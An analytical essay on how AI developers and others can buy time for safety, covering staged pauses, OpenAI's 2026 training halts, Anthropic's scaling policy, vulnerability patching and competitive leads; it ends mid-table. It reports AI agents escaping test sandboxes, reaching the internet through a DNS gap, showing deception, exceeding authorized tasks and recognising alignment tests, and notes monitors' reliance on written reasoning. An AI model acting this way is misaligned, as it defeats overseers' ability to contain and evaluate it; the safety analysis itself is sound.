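A developer can slow its own work without a treaty, an export license or a rival's consent. What it gains depends on which part it slows. It trains a model, lets its staff use it and releases it to the public at different times, and it can delay any of these steps without delaying the others.

### Training, internal use and release

A model gains its capabilities in training, first by learning to predict text (pretraining) and then by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). After training, staff may use the model for programming and research long before customers can.

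| What the developer slows | What this delays | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More capable models | Research on methods, use and sale of existing models |
| Internal use | Research that relies on the new model, and accidents during that use | Training, research with older models |
| Release | Access for customers and attackers, copying by rivals | Training and internal use |

Suppose developer A's model reaches the dangerous level during training in month 24. Staff start using it in month 25, and A plans to release it in month 27. If A postpones the release to month 33, criminals wait six more months for access, and rivals cannot train their own models on the model's answers during that time. But the model still reaches the dangerous level in month 24, so the safety margin is unchanged. From month 25, A's engineers can also use the model to help build its successor, with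 chips that would otherwise have served customers. A delayed release could therefore speed up frontier work, at least until the lost revenue starts to hold A back.

A model can also cause harm while its developer keeps it private. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for the test. The news site Transformer took the case as proof that models are running without guardrails inside AI companies.

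Slowing only training can also gain less time than expected, because researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models and small experiments. Large-scale training may then go faster when it resumes, so a two-week pause could delay the next model by less than two weeks. To reliably delay more capable models, a developer has to limit both training and the use of its best models for capabilities research, while letting safety researchers continue.

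*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pause in internal use. A few staff had been using a model that could work on a problem for a long time, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the pause but doubted that it solved the underlying problem. If a model will get around its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, better safeguards may reduce the number of incidents without changing that tendency.

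### What did OpenAI pause in 2026?

According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on July 20. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided job by job what could resume. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

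On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It slowed the release for more testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI announced the training pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

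During the slowdown, OpenAI isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and used smaller training runs to gather evidence of alignment. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so that this work could restart before the rest. It also built a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

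OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, though it still held back some smaller experimental ones. On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first only to selected organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some of the new rules outlasted the pause. For example, a model now has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

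The monitoring may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. If a project did nothing but run monitored models on a fixed number of chips, ten months of research would take twelve. Most projects would lose less time, and a company can buy more chips, but every project would need the extra computing power. The monitors also have a known weakness, which is that they rely partly on a model's written reasoning. As Fortune notes, that reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives in this way.

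The second pause began after an incident on September 20. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time the company set conditions for resuming instead of a set length for the pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it.

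Training resumed on October 1. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training environment that the company's strongest models had attacked to find weaknesses. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI also said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

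The two pauses totaled about 25 days, so they added less than a month to the safety margin, even if OpenAI was going to cross the dangerous level first and each day of pause delayed it by a full day. The new safeguards may matter more, since they protect every later training run. To that extent, OpenAI used the delay to speed up safety work, especially on security. But the first pause was not enough. Kahn points out that the September escape came after the security improvements OpenAI had announced in August.

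OpenAI has since described pausing as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which does not quantify the disadvantage.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

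OpenAI canceled a launch, which does not by itself stop a company from building on the same model or using the same methods. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the newsletter A Moveable Feed, called the cancellation one of the clearest recent examples of a company "slowing development". OpenAI's most capable models were also not training at the time, but that was because of the DNS gap, and the training pause ended three days later.

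OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new model than under the original plan. GPT-6.2 might have appeared in November anyway, so the longer wait is weak evidence about whether the decision slowed OpenAI's frontier work. In November OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

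Shelving a model can still help safety. It keeps a deceptive model away from the public, and it gives the company a financial reason to improve alignment, because a model that fails the tests earns nothing from customers. That incentive is weaker if the company can get most of a model's value by using it internally, so tests before internal use matter too.

### What do companies promise about pausing?

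Governments were asking for such promises before the 2026 incidents. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the right safeguards were not in place. Many companies then wrote similar commitments into their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share.

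OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what they should be. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI can also continue at full speed if it has the required safeguards.

The pauses of 2026 did not depend on that requirement alone. The first began before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, and a network failure caused the second. In August the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. In late September it added, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear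 power. OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet make such arguments as rigorously as those industries do.

Anthropic addressed the problem of rivals more directly in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026). Earlier versions had included a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. The new version drops it, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result "could result in a world that is less safe". What the company now undertakes to do depends on its position:

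- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will make a strong argument that it has controlled the risks before it proceeds.
- If its competitors have strong safety measures, it will at least match them. If a competitor then raises its standards further, Anthropic will try to follow but does not promise to.
- If a close competitor has weaker measures, the policy does not specify what happens. Mowshowitz considers this the most likely situation and expects that Anthropic would proceed.

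Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report if the company's decision to continue depends heavily on how its risks compare with those of other developers.

The timeline supports part of this reasoning, because a developer gains nothing by waiting after a rival has crossed the threshold. But a developer with a short lead can still gain a short delay. Anthropic's argument also depends on the premise that the world is in more danger if a less careful rival gets ahead. Several companies could believe this about each other, and then none would stop, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down.

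Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic judges its own arguments and can rewrite the policy at any time. The new version also no longer requires the company to maintain the practical ability to pause. A company that has never prepared to pause may find pausing slow and expensive in an emergency, as OpenAI did when it had to review its research jobs one at a time.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the looser design. Under version 3, the company publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months, and a bad report does not automatically block anything. Karnofsky thinks this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete, because employees need not fear that a frank assessment will stop a release. An honest report is useful to governments and outside researchers, but it buys time only if someone acts on it.

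### Slowing down even if rivals overtake

Anthropic's policy assumes that a careful developer should usually stay near the frontier. The alternative is to stop and let others pass. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race, and some strategists who write plans for leading AI companies call it "self-immolation".

Unlike a company that is burning a lead, one that drops out can move all its researchers and chips from frontier work to safety. In the earlier example, A was due to cross in month 24 and B in month 30, with safety work ready in month 36. Suppose A stops frontier work in month 12 and moves its staff and chips to safety work, which then goes 1.5 times as fast. The remaining 24 months of safety work take 16 months, so the work is ready in month 28, two months before B crosses. The margin rises from −12 months to 2. If A had stopped without moving anyone to safety, the margin would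 be −6.

The result depends on B using A's research. A can publish its methods, share code and tests, and offer to help with B's safety work. It no longer has a competitive reason to keep this research secret, though it may still want to withhold training methods that would make B's models more capable.

Dropping out can also send a costly signal. Governments and competitors may dismiss a company that warns about AI while building it as fast as possible. They have more reason to listen if it gives up profits and its place at the frontier. The signal is strongest from a leading company, because observers may suspect that one already falling behind is looking for a dignified way to quit. Another reason Carlsmith gives for dropping out is that a developer may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it does not expect them to.

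The main objection is that dropping out lets someone else take the lead. If the company that leaves was the most careful one, its departure may increase the danger. In Carlsmith's illustrative example of two countries, the risk of extinction rises from 50% to 60% if the safer country drops out and nothing else changes. The risk would fall to 10% if its example led the rival to hold back too. If its published research reduces the rival's risk to 55%, an 11% chance of the rival holding back would bring the overall risk back to 50%. If the research reduces the rival's risk to 50%, that alone offsets the increase.

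The ten-point increase also comes entirely from the assumption that the company dropping out is safer. If both sides carried a 60% risk, leaving would not increase the danger, and any safety research the rival adopted would reduce it. Companies have an interest in believing they are the careful ones. Outside evaluations could help test that belief, although a company that is careful today might become less so under pressure.

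Critics also doubt that rivals would use the research. Safety methods can take money and time, as OpenAI's monitoring does, and a company in a race may skip them. Some methods may work only on their inventors' models. Supporters reply that this argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep racing, and that such a company needs to examine what its rivals would actually adopt. A company that had left the race could focus on making safety methods cheap and easy to apply to other companies' models, and could lobby for laws that require them.

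A company that drops out also loses access to the most capable models, unless its former rivals share theirs. Its researchers may then miss problems that appear only in stronger systems. Some of its best engineers may move to a competitor to work at the frontier, which would speed that competitor up. The company could limit these losses by continuing to sell its existing models to fund safety research, but customers would gradually leave for better products.

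Few chief executives are likely to accept all this. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings, and investors in a leading AI company presumably expect it to try to stay ahead. Even strategists who see moral merit in dropping out consider it politically unrealistic inside companies. Some of them compare it to refusing to take part in an atrocity that others will commit anyway. On that view, a company is right not to cause the harm itself, whether or not dropping out buys anyone time.

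## What does speeding up safety and defenses achieve?

Speeding up safety work helps researchers get more done in the time they already have, rather than giving them more time by slowing a developer down. A developer can do this without giving up its lead, so people can agree on it more easily than on the other ways of buying time. It still fails if capabilities advance faster than the safety work, or if the people who need the results don't use them.

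### Differential technological development

Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which also appears in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues adapted it for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*. They cite the preference for low-emission technologies over dirtier ones as a precedent. A protective technology can reduce the harm from another technology, like a filter on a coal plant's chimney, or replace the harmful one, like a wind turbine.

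Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential technology development* describes a case from China's Warring States era, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

A project speeds up AI safety only if it raises the share of safety work that is finished by the time someone first crosses the dangerous level. In the two-developer example, that share is two-thirds.

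Speeding up safety can mean speeding up safety research or speeding up defenses. Safety research makes AI systems safer, such as by training them not to deceive people, but it protects the world only if whoever builds a dangerous system uses it. Defenses make the world harder to harm no matter who builds the AI system, but each defense covers only some kinds of harm. Secure software, for example, doesn't protect against an engineered biological virus. People who want to build defenses across many fields sometimes call their program "defensive acceleration".

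A defense may also need the capability it protects against. An AI model that can find security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so nobody can prepare fully before such a model exists. The developer can still decide who uses it first.

### Who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on. Anthropic instead offered it to defenders on terms set out in its *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed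 price was $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

The first agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which partners had asked for, a company spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share what they learned with others who might have similar flaws, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Many companies build on the same code, so a warning from one can protect the rest.

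Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools, so about 200 partners were a small start. But many of the partners maintain software that others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

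Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of the June announcement. OpenAI may have had one by August, when it slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. Defenders have until attackers also get such a model to prepare. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer.

### Why is finding a flaw early not enough?

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when users have installed the fix. The defender is in time if

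date the defender finds the flaw + time to verify, patch and install < date an attacker can exploit it

Suppose a defender and an attacker start looking for the same flaw on the same day, and each finds it in four weeks. The defender then needs 12 weeks to verify it, write a patch and get users to install it, while the attacker needs one week to write an attack. The attacker is ready after five weeks and the defender after 16, so users are exposed for 11 weeks.

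If both sides have a model that finds flaws ten times as fast, the attacker is ready after 1.4 weeks and the defender after 12.4. The gap is still 11 weeks, so an 11-week head start would get the defender ready just in time, but attackers can look for many more flaws in the same period. If many more reports came in and doubled the time needed for verification, patching and installation to 24 weeks, the defender would need a 23-week head start.

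Something like this flood followed the release of Mythos Preview to partners. Anthropic reported in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in a month. Some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

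Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, the count stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
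| Known to have a released patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The true share is probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports were only days old. But a patch does not protect users until they install it. Worse, attackers can compare the old and new code to find out what the patch fixed.

Organizations that control their own code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a product based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If open-source maintainers are the bottleneck, paying people to check reports and write patches may protect users more than a better flaw-finding model would.

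The security firm VulnCheck found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw. Maintainers may have found some of these flaws themselves. Similarly, another security company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. It helps when defenders find flaws independently, but it also means that attackers may find the same ones. VulnCheck also describes a set of findings that included only one confirmed vulnerability, along with three false positives and a bug with no security consequences, so counts of raw findings exaggerate what defenders have gained.

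### The flaw in HAWK

Defenders have the easiest job when nobody has installed the faulty system yet. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, intended it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

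*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. It worked with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier researchers had not exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which removed much of its appeal.

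Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. No company had to update products, because none had deployed HAWK. If the flaw had surfaced after HAWK became a standard, every user would have had to switch to another method while attackers looked for ways to exploit it.

The same project also showed where AI speeds things up less. Mythos Preview took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. (It does not break the full version of AES.)

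### What can hurried patching cost?

In November 2026, a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. A fault in the aviation agency's network led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

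Cybersecurity experts and US officials suspected that rushed patching was a major factor in recent tech outages, though the causes remained unclear (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

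The link is clearest for the National Security Agency. The director of national intelligence attributed its outage to the race to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft's case is weaker evidence. The company traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but said the outage did not stem from AI.

Even if patching caused only some of the outages, defenders have to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of breaking something. They don't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. The security researcher Josh Bressers counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. A hospital could patch those first and test other updates properly. But that percentage reflects only past attacks, and better models may let attackers exploit flaws that used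 to be too much trouble.

In the long run, defenders may gain more from AI than attackers. They can use it to check new code before release, so fewer flaws reach users. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a lasting advantage but warns that the transition is dangerous, because people now find flaws much faster than they fix them.

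### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Patches protect people from an attack by any AI system, but making a system less likely to attack takes alignment research. Developers can test only a small sample of the situations a model will face, so good behavior learned in training has to carry over to situations they haven't tested.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. They reported that this training reduced misbehavior to about zero in one test that put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas, a quite different role from giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

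But when the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Developers could therefore mistake improvement on a familiar test for a general change in behavior.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes that problem as common. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one kind of training that generalizes and one that doesn't. Together, the two accounts suggest that researchers have promising methods but cannot yet rely on them.

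Alignment tests may also be getting less trustworthy. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study in which AI investigators examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test might behave well only during the test. As models improve, researchers have to make their tests more realistic to keep learning as much from them.

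### Are capabilities pulling ahead?

Recent evidence on the pace of capabilities comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

METR fitted two straight lines to these data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

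That does not mean that capabilities as a whole are advancing seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out the capability gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. Loss therefore understates how fast OpenAI was advancing before the break, so the factor of seven exaggerates the speedup.

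The acceleration may also be temporary. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress should slow again once the company has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of test data was small.

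Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

None of this can be compared directly with the alignment results. METR's estimate is a rate for one ingredient of capability at one company, while Kutasov and colleagues tested whether particular methods worked, not how fast alignment is improving. To tell whether safety or capability is advancing faster, researchers would need to know how much safety work the dangerous level of capability requires and what share of it they complete each year. They might get part of the answer by planting the same kinds of hidden misbehavior in each new generation of models and recording how much their monitors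 catch.

The evidence so far suggests that the gap between capabilities and safety is growing, though how quickly is much less certain. Pretraining has sped up at OpenAI, alignment training still often fails to generalize, and models increasingly recognize tests designed to catch misbehavior.

Pachocki wants developers to tie the pace of capabilities directly to progress in safety. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, under this proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies held back by a limit on pretraining could push reinforcement learning harder instead, which brings its own alignment problems.

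### Does safety research speed up capabilities too?

Critics of speeding up safety research argue that much of it also makes AI more capable, and so brings a dangerous level of capability closer. Reinforcement learning is one example. Kaplan notes that it teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well as to be honest and harmless. More efficient reinforcement learning could make models better at all of these.

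The best-known example is a method in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into frontier work.

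The same study also contains evidence for the other side. The training made models worse at some standard language tasks. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and could reduce it by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. People's preference for the smaller model's answers does not show that it knew more or reasoned better than GPT-3. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have found a similar method before long. Alignment researchers may have brought the resulting boom forward by a year or by a few months, and nobody knows which.

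Supporters of safety research reply that projects differ in how closely they are tied to capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety tests rose with their general capabilities, but scores on others did not. A funder can therefore look for work that a company interested only in performance would have little reason to do, such as building tests for deception or protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI's monitoring even makes frontier work more expensive. Automated alignment research is harder to judge, because a system that can do it may also be able to do capabilities research.

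A discovery can speed up capabilities somewhat and still be acceptable if it speeds up safety by a larger percentage. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, and a discovery helps each group as much as 10 extra researchers would. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, safety work speeds up by 10% and capabilities by 1%. In the two-developer example, this raises the share of safety work done when A crosses from 67% to about 73%. But a training method that speeds up capabilities by 12% and safety by 10% would lower the share to about 65%.

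Choosing only projects with no commercial use also has a drawback. ChatGPT's training method spread through the industry, even among developers with little interest in safety, because it made products better. Companies need some other reason to adopt a method that only makes a model safer, such as regulation or a very low cost.

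## Is a lead the same as time for safety?

A lead gives a developer only the option to slow down without falling behind. Opponents of slowing down often argue that a careful country or company must stay ahead to have this option, and they are right that a developer level with its rival lacks it. But in the two-developer example, A's six-month lead adds nothing to the safety margin while A keeps going at full speed. To get time for safety from its lead, A has to use it, know roughly how long it is, and keep B from shortening it by copying A's methods.

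Gan's model of two countries separates having a lead from using one. With the follower six months behind and both racing, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader does safety research during a 12-month pause, the longest it can take without losing first place, the chance falls to 29%. If better security halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the leader can pause for up to 15.2 months. The risk then falls to 25% if it still pauses for only 12 months, and to 18% if it pauses for the full 15.2. Most of the benefit of the longer lead therefore comes from the longer pause. These percentages, too, are illustrative, and they assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

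A country or company with a longer lead may not want to use it for safety. Trump, for example, wants to keep the American lead, and slowing down for safety would give some of it up. Companies face a similar temptation, because it can always seem better to wait and be careful next year, when their lead might be longer. Under Anthropic's policy, the company should do more for safety when it has a significant lead, but someone has to work out whether it has one.

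### How large are present leads?

Researchers usually compare models' test scores and then convert the difference into months. The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

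score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores. This gives hard tests their proper weight and allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point is worth about 26 days.

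*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, used it to place Moonshot's Kimi K3, and did the same with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
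|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, ECI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson, ECI |
| Kimi K3 behind the American frontier, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01, ECI |
| Kimi K3 behind the American frontier, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |

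The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at those. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, where it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Some published gaps are differences in scores rather than months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Converting that gap into time requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

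Even with a good index, converting points to months is rough. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 ECI points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year, rather than four. The two methods can give such different results because scores jump when new models are released. Kimi K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At the same rate, that interval spans almost four months, nearly as long as the gap.

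Leads among American companies are shorter-lived. Measured against the ECI trend, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead that December. Google DeepMind has ranged from slightly ahead of the trend to 7.2 months behind it, and xAI from 1 month behind to 11.5 months behind. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, which would mean Anthropic's lead was growing. But without one model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate drops to 18.1. A company that plans to use its lead over American competitors may lose it when they release their next models.

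All these estimates measure the backward gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A leader considering a pause needs a forecast of the forward gap, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its April announcement, with a 90% range of about 7 to 10.6 months. The backward gap was about five months and the projected forward gap nearly nine, mainly because Mythos Preview was such a large step. New restrictions may have lengthened both. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

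Outsiders also see only what companies announce. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it. If that version was as good as the later one, the forward gap was closer to ten months. Anthropic can't be sure of its lead either, because it doesn't know its rivals' unreleased models. If it thinks it is six months ahead but may be only three, it could lose its lead by slowing down for six months, or leave half the time it has unused by slowing down for only three.

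### How long can a leader wait?

A leader can sometimes wait longer than its lead, because once it stops, its rival has less and less left to learn from it. In a simple version of Gan's model, the gap in capability is *G*. B's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and learning from A closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If A stops, B catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a*

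The ratio *u* is B's progress from A divided by B's progress by itself, at the moment A stops. If *u* is about 4, 80% of B's progress comes from A, and A can wait about twice as long as its lead. If B learns nothing from A, the waiting time equals the lead.

In Gan's full scenario, computing power also keeps growing. A six-month lead then gives the leader 12 months if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, 7.6 months if it gets 41%, and 6 months if it gets none. If the follower also has as much computing power as the leader, the time falls to 4.4 months, because the follower makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at that stage. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. Gan derives the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a six-month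 lead gives the leader 4.4 months or 12.

None of these waits applies if the follower steals the leader's finished model.

### Where do the times in Greenblatt's plans come from?

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the takeover risk for each of plans A to E, meaning the chance that misaligned AI systems seize control from people. The time in these plans comes from different sources, though people often read the plans as a scale of how much time the world gets.

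| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety | How the plan gains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Joint pause |
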